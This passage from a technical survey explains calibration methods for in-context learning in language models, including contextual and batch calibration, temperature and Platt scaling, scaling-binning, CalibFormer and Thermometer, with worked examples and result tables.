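Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate this with a deliberately absurd example. Llama 3.1 had to choose a sentiment for an enthusiastic product review from five sensible labels and a sixth, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The raw probabilities favoured "positive", although "very positive" was right. After contextual calibration, the Dickens passage had a probability of 0.99. Length normalisation alone also favoured the passage, because its wording is familiar.

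Combining the two steps solved the problem. Their normalised contextual calibration first takes the nth root of an n-token label's probability and then divides by the same quantity for content-free inputs:

corrected(y) ∝ p(y | x)^(1/n) / p(y | content-free)^(1/n)

In the example, this correction gave "very positive" a probability of 0.81 and the passage 0.04. The familiar wording raises the passage's score equally for the review and for an empty input, so its effect cancels out.

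On eight datasets with five demonstrations, the method raised the average macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 63.5, and that of GPT-J from 38.7 to 49.9. Contextual calibration without the root scored 15.4 and 12.9 for the two models respectively. The improvement was greatest on datasets with many long labels. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of customer query, Llama's score rose from 37.8 to 59.5. On AG's News it fell from 83.8 to 78.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the model already sees all four AG's News labels in the five demonstrations, which leaves little to correct. Two other ways of estimating the bias did slightly better for Llama once they included the root. Domain-context calibration averaged 65.6 and batch calibration 65.9.

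### Shifting confidence and shrinking it

The effect of bias correction on confidence is easiest to see in log-odds. For two labels, the log-odds of the positive one are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. If the content-free input has a probability of a for positive, contextual calibration gives

new log-odds = old log-odds − ln(a / (1 − a))

The last term is the same for every input. In the first example, the log-odds went from 0.41 to 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, which is a probability of 39%. The other methods that divide by an estimated bias also subtract a constant from the log-odds, but a different one.

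A uniformly overconfident model has a different problem. Its log-odds are too large in both directions, so they need to shrink towards zero:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T, with T greater than 1

This is what temperature scaling does. Subtracting a constant lowers the model's confidence in one label but raises it in the other.

Suppose a model labels half of all reviews positive, with 98.9% confidence, and the other half negative, with 80% confidence. It is right 80% of the time in both groups. Its log-odds for the positive label are 4.50 and −1.39, which average 1.56, so batch calibration would subtract 1.56 from both.

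| | Confidence in positive answers | Confidence in negative answers | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 98.9% | 80% | 80% | 9.5% | 0.71 |
| After subtracting 1.56 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 0.64 |
| After also dividing by 2.12 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.50 |

The shift removes the bias completely and improves the NLL, but it worsens the ECE. The bias had made the negative answers look well calibrated by accident, and without it, the model's overconfidence affects both labels. Only the division corrects this overconfidence. Depending on the model and the task, bias correction can also lower ECE, especially when it turns many wrong answers into right ones.

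The argument also holds for more than two labels, since the correction changes the log-odds between any two of them by a constant. Zhou and colleagues extend batch calibration by using labelled data to learn how strong the correction should be, but this only multiplies the constant, so it can't shrink confidence either. In surprise calibration, the constant varies with the demonstrations but not with the input. Prototypical calibration is an exception, because probabilities based on its clusters could shrink or stretch the model's confidence. However, the method uses the clusters only to pick a label.

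Published experiments can't settle how often bias correction helps confidence, because few of these papers measured it:

| Method | How it estimates the bias | Data needed | What its developers or testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | "N/A" and similar inputs | None | Accuracy |
| Domain-conditional PMI | A phrase typical of the task | None | Accuracy |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | About 50 unlabelled texts | Macro-F1 |
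| Batch calibration | Average over real inputs | About 10 unlabelled inputs | Accuracy |
| Prototypical calibration | Clusters of outputs | Over 500 unlabelled inputs | Accuracy |
| RBCorr | Average over a balanced sample | About 100 labelled examples | Accuracy and label bias |
| In-Context Calibration | Each demonstration classified with the others' help | The demonstrations | Macro-F1 |
| Surprise calibration | Surprise at each demonstration's label | Labelled training examples | Accuracy |
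| Normalised contextual calibration | Content-free inputs, adjusted for label length | None | Macro-F1 and ECE |

Only Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report ECE, which they measured for Llama 3.1 8B across their eight datasets. ECE was 0.635 for contextual calibration without length normalisation, 0.135 for length normalisation alone and 0.133 for the two combined. Applying contextual calibration after length normalisation raised macro-F1 by almost nine points but barely changed ECE.

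Length normalisation itself probably produced much of the effect, because taking a root lowers confidence. If two three-token labels have probabilities of 0.512 and 0.008, the first has a confidence of 98% once the two are scaled to sum to 1. Their cube roots are 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers that confidence to 80%. When all labels have n tokens, taking the nth root is the same as temperature scaling with T = n. This may not be the right temperature, since the number of tokens in a label is unrelated to how overconfident the model is. With length normalisation alone, most of Llama's confidences were between 10% and 50%, while its macro-F1 was 54.7, which suggests that the root lowered them too far.

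### Uneven labels and reversed scales

Dividing out a bias gives all labels equal prior probability. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the corrected probabilities will be too low for positive and too high for negative. Someone who knows the true proportions can multiply the corrected probabilities by them and rescale.

Batch calibration can also reduce accuracy when the labels are uneven, because it corrects for frequent "positive" predictions whether they come from a bias or from most of the reviews being positive. For example, a model might classify a batch of 90 positive and 10 negative reviews perfectly, giving log-odds of 3 to half of the positive reviews, 1 to the other half and −2 to the negative ones. Subtracting the average of 1.6 lowers the second group to −0.6, so the model now calls those 45 positive reviews negative, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 55%.

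Zhou and colleagues' results show signs of this. In a single run of PaLM 2-S without demonstrations, batch calibration noticeably lowered accuracy on four of the 13 datasets:

| Dataset | No correction | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CB | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 69.1% | 65.0% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| BoolQ | 86.5% | 84.0% |

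These are also the four datasets with the most uneven labels. In MRPC, QQP and BoolQ, between 60% and 70% of the examples share one label, and fewer than one in ten CB examples have the label "maybe". With one demonstration per class, however, the same model gained accuracy on all four, rising from 45.7% to 78.2% on CB. The demonstrations had apparently introduced so much bias that correcting for it helped even when the estimate was flawed.

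Learning the strength of the correction from labelled data helped most on the same kind of dataset, adding nine points on CB and six on MRPC, compared with an average of one point across all 13 datasets. In-Context Calibration averages over the demonstrations in the prompt, so it may have a similar weakness if one class has many more demonstrations than another.

When labels form a scale, a model's predictions can also depend on the scale's direction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten recent models to rate film reviews from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", and then reversed the scale in the instructions and all the demonstrations. A perfectly consistent model would reverse its ratings too, but the meaning of between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of predictions changed.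 Reordering the demonstrations changed between 10% and 33% of predictions, and changing whether they came before or after the review changed between 13.5% and 61.5%.

These rates measure stability and do not directly measure accuracy or calibration. Some of the changes may be random. When the models sampled their answers instead of always giving the most probable one, four of the ten changed their predictions about as often between two runs of the same prompt as when the scale was reversed.

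Neither contextual calibration nor PriDe reduced the sensitivity to reversed scales, probably because both subtract a fixed bias towards certain answers, such as "5", whereas reversing the scale may affect the prediction for each review differently. Having the model compare several items with one another worked better. It reduced the share of changed predictions by 18.1 points with little loss of accuracy, although the benefit varied between models.

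## Rescaling confidence with extra labelled examples

Bias correction does not fix log-odds that are too large in both directions. Fixing them requires comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on labelled examples it was not trained on. Recalibration methods use these examples to fit a small function that turns the model's scores into new probabilities, without changing the model itself.

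### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every label's score s by the same number T:

q(y) = exp(s_y / T) / Σ exp(s_k / T)

Suppose a model gives a news item a score of 4 for world news, 2 for business and 1 for sport. Its probabilities then depend on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | World | Business | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
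| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The method also works without access to the scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the same result.

The usual way to choose T is to minimise the NLL on the labelled examples. If a model labels ten reviews with a margin of 3 (95% confidence) and gets eight right, the NLL is lowest at T = 2.16, which lowers the model's confidence to 80%. But if it gets all ten right, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted confidence approaches 100%. This can easily happen with few labels. A 95% accurate classifier will get all ten right 60% of the time, and 30 out of 30 right 21% of the time.

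Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, so that the method never raises confidence. That would be a poor choice for a model like LLaMA-30B on SST-2, which was mostly underconfident and needed T below 1.

### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and scaling-binning

Platt scaling is for two labels. It fits two numbers, a and b, to the log-odds z of the positive label:

q(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

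Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b, so it can remove overconfidence and label bias together. With b = 0, it is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to K labels by multiplying the scores by a K × K matrix and adding a constant for each label. For the 14 categories of DBPedia, it fits 210 numbers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that never changes a predicted label.

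Isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence should not mean lower accuracy. Among all functions f that never decrease, it picks the one that minimises

Σ (f(c_i) − r_i)²

where c_i and r_i are the confidence and outcome of prediction i, as in the Brier score. Take five predictions with confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, of which the second, fourth and fifth are right. The result is 0 for the lowest, 0.5 for the next two and 1 for the top two. Such extreme values show how easily the method overfits a small sample.

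Histogram binning divides the predictions into bins and replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its bin. With 30 labelled examples in a bin and 80% accuracy, that share has a standard deviation of 7 points. Kumar and colleagues designed scaling-binning to reduce this noise:

1. Fit a smooth function g, such as Platt scaling, to one part of the labelled data.
2. Apply g to a second part and choose B bins that each contain the same number of its outputs.
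3. Apply g to a third part and compute the average output in each bin. A new prediction gets the average of the bin it falls into.

Only the first step uses the labels. The outputs of g in a bin are usually close together, so their average varies much less than the share of right answers. To reach a calibration error of ε, the number of examples needed is proportional to B/ε² for histogram binning and to 1/ε² + B for scaling-binning, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. Its calibrator can output only B different values, so the remaining error can be measured.

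### Recalibrating Llama-2

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a single temperature was often the most effective remedy for overconfident image and document classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this also holds for in-context learning with Llama-2 7B. They used the training split to fit temperatures in three ways: one temperature fitted without demonstrations and applied to every prompt, one for each number of demonstrations, or one for each fixed prompt. They did the same with scaling-binning, using ten bins.

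The table shows ECE in per cent. The averages cover prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations. They are calculated from the individual results because several of the paper's printed averages don't match those results. For example, for SST-2 with one temperature per number of demonstrations, the printed average is 13.9%, but the six results average 8.2%.

| | No recalibration | Temperature: one for all | Per number | Per prompt | Scaling-binning: one for all | Per number | Per prompt |
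|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, one demonstration | 22.3 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| SST-2, average | 9.9 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AG's News, average | 9.1 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| RTE, average | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| CB, average | 20.9 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can't easily fix miscalibration in ICL, whereas scaling-binning brings ECE below 10%. Scaling-binning did so on SST-2 and AG's News, but it left ECE at 10% or more in 12 of 18 cases on CB and 8 of 18 on RTE. CB's test set is so small that even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 10% or more.

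Temperature scaling also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Fitting one temperature per prompt lowered ECE in 21 of 24 cases, and on RTE it had a lower average ECE than scaling-binning. Without demonstrations, the three strategies are the same procedure, yet their temperature scaling results on AG's News differed by up to 1.6 points, so small differences between them mean little.

### Does in-context learning resist temperature scaling?

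A temperature fitted to a model's prompt would remove nearly all of the error if the model were equally overconfident or underconfident about every answer. On SST-2 with one demonstration, 17.6% remained. Label bias is a likely reason, since a single demonstration shows only one of the two labels. This bias shifts the log-odds, and dividing them by a constant can't undo a shift.

A temperature can do little in this case. For example, suppose a prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the positive label for every review. Without this shift, the log-odds would be 2 for half the reviews and −2 for the other half, and the model would be perfectly calibrated.

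| | Confidence in positive answers | Confidence in negative answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased prompt | 97.1% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 17.4% |
| After the best temperature, 1.41 | 92.3% | 58.8% | 88.1% | 16.8% |
| After Platt scaling | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0% |

The temperature lowers both confidences, although one of them was already too low. Platt scaling removes the shift, but only if it is fitted to this prompt. If a second prompt shifts the log-odds by 1.5 in the other direction, fitting a single Platt function to both prompts gives b = 0 and corrects neither shift.

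This explanation fits Llama-2's results. With one demonstration, its accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, as it would if some prompts strongly biased the model towards one label. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the model predicted each label, so the explanation remains untested.

The fitting procedure may also be partly to blame. The paper's pseudocode divides a quantity by the temperature and then applies a softmax, but the paper elsewhere defines that quantity as a probability. Standard temperature scaling uses scores or log-probabilities. If the code follows the pseudocode, label probabilities of 99% and 99.99% would lead to almost the same confidence at any moderate temperature.

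Temperature scaling works better on instruction-tuned models that are overconfident throughout. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. This lowered the average ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 9.8%. MMLU has only about 250 test questions per subject, so much of the remaining error could be due to chance.

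Luo and colleagues also developed a version that needs no labels. It sets the temperature to bring the instruction-tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to those of a well-calibrated base model, using only questions that both models answer the same way. Questions they disagree on would push the temperature too high. For example, if there are four options and the base model gives less than 25% to the tuned model's answer, the best-matching temperature for that question is infinite. This version reached an average ECE of 8.6% on MMLU. With Gemma 3 as the base model, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

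### Reading scaling-binning's low scores

The binning step is unlikely to explain why scaling-binning did so much better than temperature scaling on SST-2. Replacing every confidence in a bin with the bin's average doesn't change the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin, so it doesn't change the ECE either if the ECE uses the same bins. Most of the difference must therefore come from the function fitted in the first step, or from how the error was measured. Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate sigmoid for each class in their image experiments, which allows a shift as well as a rescaling. If Zhang and colleagues' code did the same, the comparison was partly between Platt scaling and temperature scaling.

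The 0.7% on SST-2 with one demonstration is also suspiciously low. Llama-2's average accuracy in that setting was 75% in the main experiments, which used 300 test reviews. With that many reviews, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 75% confidence would still have an expected ECE of about 2%. Because accuracy varied so much between runs, a calibrator shared by all the prompts would also have to track that variation to within a percentage point.

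Pooling the predictions from all runs before computing ECE could explain both, because errors from different prompts would cancel. The recalibration experiment does seem to differ from the main one, since Llama-2's ECE on RTE without demonstrations or recalibration is 10.8% in that experiment and 4.4% in the main results.

A low ECE could also mean that the calibrator gives nearly every answer the same confidence. This would happen if g were nearly flat, because all ten bin values would then be almost equal. Using ten bins would do little harm by itself, since it raises the Brier score by only 0.0002 if g is calibrated and its outputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report only ECE for this experiment, so ruling out nearly constant confidence would require a Brier score or an AUROC.

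### Linear Probe Calibration

Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, fit a method similar to matrix scaling for each prompt. It takes the list of label probabilities p and computes

corrected = softmax(Ap + b)

where A is a K × K matrix and b contains one number per label. Each training example is a complete prompt, with the usual demonstrations followed by another labelled input. Gradient descent adjusts A and b to minimise the cross-entropy. Contextual calibration has the same form, but it takes A from the model's response to "N/A" and sets b to zero.

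With two labels, the new log-odds are a linear function of the original probability, not of the original log-odds. The method therefore barely distinguishes a probability of 99% from one of 99.99%, but it can adjust both the decision threshold and the model's confidence.

The table shows results (in per cent) without demonstrations, before and after the correction. TREC contains questions classified by the type of answer they need, SST-5 is a five-label version of SST-2, and Subj contains sentences labelled as objective or subjective.

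| Dataset | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J ECE | Llama-2 13B accuracy | Llama-2 13B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.3 → 74.3 | 5.9 → 4.6 | 56.3 → 75.3 | 17.7 → 12.6 |
| SST-5 | 33.7 → 46.0 | 22.5 → 9.7 | 34.0 → 47.3 | 17.6 → 11.0 |
| AG's News | 36.0 → 64.3 | 28.6 → 5.8 | 73.3 → 85.7 | 12.9 → 9.4 |
| TREC | 24.7 → 70.7 | 29.3 → 16.1 | 48.7 → 75.0 | 21.4 → 7.8 |
| DBPedia | 19.7 → 69.3 | 27.1 → 5.0 | 54.7 → 90.7 | 20.0 → 11.2 |
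| RTE | 55.6 → 56.7 | 4.7 → 4.2 | 66.1 → 69.0 | 3.7 → 6.0 |
| Subj | 65.7 → 70.7 | – | 47.3 → 48.3 | 31.8 → 11.9 |

ECE fell in 12 of 13 cases. It rose for RTE with Llama-2, but the increase was small enough to be chance. The accuracy gains were smaller when the prompt contained demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, average accuracy over the seven datasets rose from 69.7% to 76.4% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 81.2% for Llama-2.

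Abbas and colleagues also found that contextual calibration lowered ECE on four of the six datasets for GPT-J and six of the seven for Llama-2, but raised GPT-J's ECE on SST-2 from 5.9% to 19.7%. Removing label bias without labelled examples can therefore improve confidence estimates, but does not do so reliably.

The method can work with very few labels. GPT-2 XL reached its best accuracy on Subj with only five extra examples, but the GPT-J results used between 30 and 300, depending on the dataset and the number of demonstrations. Abbas and colleagues also searched for a good step size, number of training passes and set of demonstrations, and comparing these settings requires labels too.

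### Other uses for the labels

Extra labelled examples could go into the prompt instead. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, going from one demonstration to eight lowered Llama-2's ECE on SST-2 from 22.3% to 4.9% without any recalibration. This improvement was larger than any fitted temperature achieved, and it took only seven more labels. Accuracy also rose, from 75.4% to 92.5% in the main results. But on AG's News, ECE rose from 5.7% to 12.3%, so demonstrations are not a dependable substitute for recalibration.

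Abbas and colleagues compared the two uses directly with GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. They started with four demonstrations and added ten labelled examples, either to the prompt or as training data for their method. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| | SST-2 | TREC | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 66.3 | 24.0 | 52.8 |
| Ten more demonstrations | 68.9 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Ten examples for Linear Probe Calibration | 86.2 | 45.9 | 72.9 |
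| Contextual calibration, no extra labels | 78.9 | 41.3 | 67.8 |

Fitting the correction was the better use of the ten labels on all three datasets. But contextual calibration achieved well over half of that gain without those labels. Much of the benefit therefore comes from removing label bias.

Hidden Calibration, from *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024), uses labelled examples to classify inputs without relying on label words. It runs 16 labelled prompts per class through the model and averages the final internal representation for each class. A new input gets the label of the nearest average. With OPT-2.7B, one labelled example per class was enough to beat ICL that used the same labels as demonstrations. The experiments measured macro-F1 and accuracy, so they are not evidence about confidence, despite the method's name. Turning the distances into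 probabilities would require a fitted scale, such as a temperature.

It is harder to judge whether the labels would help more as fine-tuning data. On AG's News, Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-2 13B had 73.3% accuracy without fine-tuning and 85.7% with their correction. Training it with LoRA on 120 examples gave at most 73.7%, or 85.7% with the correction. LoRA hardly changed the model, probably because the step size was only 0.0000015. With 6,000 examples, LoRA reached 89.0% and the correction added nothing. Fine-tuning can do much more with a small sample than the 120-example LoRA result suggests. LM-BFF brought RoBERTa-large to 92.7% on SST-2 with 32 labels, whereas GPT-J with four demonstrations needed 100 extra labels to go from 88.9% to 94.9%.

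## Calibrators that learn from the demonstrations

Most recalibration methods need labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. But the demonstrations are also labelled, and the model predicts each label as it processes the prompt. For example, just before the fourth demonstration's label, the model has processed three labelled examples and a new input, so its probabilities for the next word are a 3-shot prediction. The label that follows shows whether that prediction was right. A prompt with k demonstrations therefore yields k predictions with known outcomes, which form a small validation set.

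Tan and colleagues use these predictions to correct label bias. Dhar and colleagues use them to correct confidence, with ordinary temperature scaling and with a small network called CalibFormer.

### Fitting a temperature inside the prompt

The simpler method, TS-AR, fits one temperature T to each prompt by minimising the NLL of the demonstrations' labels:

−Σ ln q_T(y_i | x_i, demonstrations 1 to i − 1)

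Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews. The model predicts their labels with confidences of 70%, 95%, 90% and 95%, and only the third prediction is wrong. The best temperature is then 2.25, which lowers a confidence of 95% on the test review to 79%. If the third prediction had also been right, the temperature would have fallen to 0.01, the bottom of the search range, and the confidence on the test review would have risen to almost 100%.

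Because the sample is small, a model often gets every demonstration right. A model that is right 90% of the time will do so in 59% of prompts with five demonstrations.

TS-AR also mixes predictions made with different numbers of demonstrations, from none for the first label to k − 1 for the last. TS-FS avoids this by predicting each demonstration's label from (k − 1)/2 of the others, drawn at random (four when k = 9). TS-FS needs a separate query for each demonstration, but TS-AR can take all its predictions from a single pass through the prompt.

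### How CalibFormer works

CalibFormer estimates the probability that the language model's answer is right. At each position in the prompt, it receives five numbers:

1. the probability of the model's top label for the current input
2. the probability of its second choice
3. whether its previous prediction was right (1 or 0)
4. the probability it gave to the true label of the previous demonstration
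5. the squared error of that probability, (1 − p)²

The last three numbers describe the previous demonstration because the current label is still unknown. For the first demonstration, they are set to the neutral values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. All five numbers lie between 0 and 1 however many labels the task has, and none depends on the wording of the input or the names of the labels.

A causal transformer, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones and itself, turns this sequence into a probability at every position. It has 12 layers and 0.61 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the 8-billion-parameter models it was designed to work with. Training minimises the cross-entropy between its output ĉ and the outcome a, which is 1 if the language model's prediction was right:

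loss = −Σ [a_t ln ĉ_t + (1 − a_t) ln(1 − ĉ_t)], for t = 6 and later

Leaving out the first five positions gives CalibFormer at least five earlier outcomes to learn from. Dhar and colleagues found that when they included these positions, it learned shortcuts from the training tasks that did not carry over to new ones.

The training data came from three models (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) on ten tasks. There were 5,000 sequences for each pair of model and task, each containing 20 demonstrations and a test input. The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so Dhar and colleagues augmented the data in two ways to make it more varied.

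The first divides all the scores in a sequence by a random temperature between 1 and at most 2, which makes the model less confident but leaves its predictions unchanged. The second softens the model's probabilities with a temperature, then replaces the true labels with labels drawn at random from the softened probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model would be perfectly calibrated, because a label with a probability of 80% would be right 80% of the time. At a temperature of 4, a two-label prediction with 98% confidence would be right only 73% of the time. Training includes mild and strong versions, so CalibFormer learns to lower confidence that is too high and keep confidence that is already accurate.

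### From one number to a probability for every label

CalibFormer outputs only ĉ, the probability that the predicted label is right. To get probabilities for the other labels, the method searches for the temperature at which the top label's probability equals ĉ. In the earlier example, the news item scored 4 for world news, 2 for business and 1 for sport. If ĉ is 63%, the temperature is 2, which gives business 23% and sport 14%.

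With K labels, no temperature can lower the top label's probability below 1/K, because even an infinite temperature only makes the labels equally probable. If CalibFormer's estimate for the news item were 25%, the temperature search would stop at its upper limit of 100 and return probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 33%, so the stated confidence would be nine percentage points higher than CalibFormer's estimate.

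The problem is most serious with two labels. An estimate of 30% means that the other label is right 70% of the time, but the method keeps the original prediction and reports about 50% for each. A system that only decides whether to send an answer to a human reviewer can avoid this by using ĉ directly.

### Results on new models and tasks

Dhar and colleagues tested CalibFormer on eight tasks and four models that it had not been trained on, though one, Qwen3.5-9B, belongs to the same family as a training model. The tasks included choosing among 47 tools, recognising 60 kinds of request to a voice assistant and answering medical exam questions. The table shows average smooth ECE in per cent, first for randomly chosen demonstrations, then for demonstrations similar to the test input. The Gemini averages cover only four of the tasks.

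| Method | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 25.7 / 18.3 | 10.2 / 8.3 | 20.9 / 18.0 | 12.2 / 10.2 |
| In-Context Calibration | 27.8 / – | – | – | – |
| Average over five orders of the demonstrations | 21.4 / 14.1 | – | – | – |
| TS-AR | 9.1 / 8.4 | 7.3 / 6.6 | 7.6 / 7.0 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| TS-FS | 9.1 / 8.6 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 6.7 / 6.6 |
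| CalibFormer | 7.2 / 6.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 5.5 / 5.2 | 4.5 / 4.0 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average ECE in every column. On the three models with public weights, it had or tied for the lowest ECE in 41 of 48 individual comparisons. One exception was Phi-4-mini's decision whether to call a tool, where CalibFormer reduced ECE from 36.4% to 13.1% but TS-FS reduced it to 11.4%.

Some of the remaining error is probably chance, because each run used only 300 test inputs, or 200 for Gemini. Even a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100% would have a smooth ECE of roughly 3.5% on 300 inputs and 4% on 200. CalibFormer's averages for Gemini are therefore about as low as a perfectly calibrated model's would be on this test.

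With random demonstrations, TS-AR lowered ECE for Qwen and Gemini but raised their Brier scores, from 0.308 to 0.321 for Qwen and from 0.246 to 0.261 for Gemini. CalibFormer lowered the Brier scores to 0.298 and 0.223. TS-AR probably raised them because it fits a new temperature to a handful of outcomes in every prompt. These temperatures vary by chance, so two equally difficult inputs can receive very different confidences. The resulting errors partly cancel in ECE, which averages over many prompts, but they add to the Brier score.

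In-Context Calibration, which divides out a label bias estimated from the demonstrations, made Phi's calibration worse and lowered its average accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. The test used a simplified version that leaves out the shuffled texts in Jang and colleagues' original method, but the number of labels may be the larger problem. On the task with 60 possible requests, ECE rose from 21.2% to 28.9%. With only a few demonstrations, the estimated bias is likely to be highest for the labels that appear in the prompt, so dividing by it lowers those labels' probabilities.

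### Similar and random demonstrations

Dhar and colleagues found similar demonstrations by representing each text as a vector and choosing the training examples closest to the test input. This improved calibration mostly by improving accuracy. Phi's average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 69.8%, while its ECE fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence rose by only about three points, from 85% to 88%.

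The individual tasks fit this explanation. The table shows Phi's results in per cent before recalibration:

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, similar | ECE, random | ECE, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool? (47 labels) | 61.8 | 84.4 | 23.0 | 9.4 |
| Which request? (60) | 58.5 | 83.0 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 69.7 | 70.6 | 21.8 | 18.3 |
| Does a review describe something hypothetical? (2) | 78.0 | 76.6 | 15.3 | 17.1 |

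In tasks with dozens of labels, a similar example often has the right label, so the model can copy that label. Similar examples help much less when each question has its own answer, as in CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell slightly and ECE rose.

Recalibration remained useful with similar demonstrations. It reduced Phi's ECE by another 12 points with CalibFormer and 10 with TS-AR.

### What the transformer adds

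A much simpler calibrator works almost as well as CalibFormer. Dhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on seven numbers: the top two probabilities for the test input and the averages of the five features over the demonstrations. Across Phi, Qwen and Gemma, with 5 to 15 demonstrations, it reduced average ECE from 18.12% to 5.74%, compared with 5.41% for CalibFormer. That is 97% of CalibFormer's reduction, with only eight parameters. The order of the demonstrations affects the logistic regression only through the model's predictions.

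Two other ingredients matter more than the transformer. One is training on many prompts, and the other is predicting the confidence directly instead of a temperature. The table compares calibrators with and without each of them:

| | Fitted to each prompt separately | Trained on many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | TS-AR: about 7.7% | Transformer that outputs a temperature: 7.5% |
| Confidence predicted more flexibly | Beta calibration: 8.6%; isotonic regression: 11.1% | Logistic regression: 5.7%; CalibFormer: 5.4% |

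Beta calibration is related to Platt scaling and has three adjustable parameters. The TS-AR figure is an average from the main experiment, which may have used different numbers of demonstrations, so the comparison is approximate. Still, neither ingredient helped much without the other.

Isotonic regression did poorly because flexible methods need more data than one prompt contains. Training on many prompts teaches a calibrator how much a few outcomes should change its confidence estimates. After five correct predictions out of five, TS-AR raises confidence to nearly 100%. A calibrator with a uniform prior over accuracy would estimate 6/7, or 86%, and training can replace that prior with a more realistic one.

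No temperature can undo the effect of a biased prompt, but a calibrator that predicts confidence directly can lower high confidences and raise low ones for the same prompt.

When CalibFormer also received a vector representing the text of each input, its ECE on new tasks rose to 8.46% because it had memorised features of the training tasks. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge the answers of eight models, including its own, from the text of the question and the answer. This judge worked well on models outside the training set, cutting the ECE for Qwen3-32B's answers from 7.3% to 2.9%, but transferred less well to new datasets. It needed recalibration with 5% of a new dataset to match the ECE of a judge trained on that dataset. The standard CalibFormer may transfer to new tasks so easily because it does not receive information about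 their content.

### Thermometer, an earlier reusable calibrator

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, also trained one calibrator for use on many tasks, but theirs needs no labels from the new task at all. A small network takes the language model's final internal representation h of an input and outputs a temperature. The method averages these temperatures over N unlabelled inputs from the task:

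T = (1/N) Σ ψ(h(x_n))

It then uses this one temperature for the whole task. Shen and colleagues trained the network ψ by minimising the NLL on labelled examples from other tasks, with a weak penalty on extreme temperatures.

They tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each time training on the other 56. The table shows average ECE in per cent, together with results for BIG-bench, a more varied collection from which they used 23 tasks:

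| Method | Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | Llama-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | Flan-T5-XL, MMLU | Flan-T5-XL, BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 26.0 | 23.3 | 18.1 | 19.2 |
| One temperature fitted to the other tasks | 11.9 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Thermometer | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Temperature fitted to the test labels | 6.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

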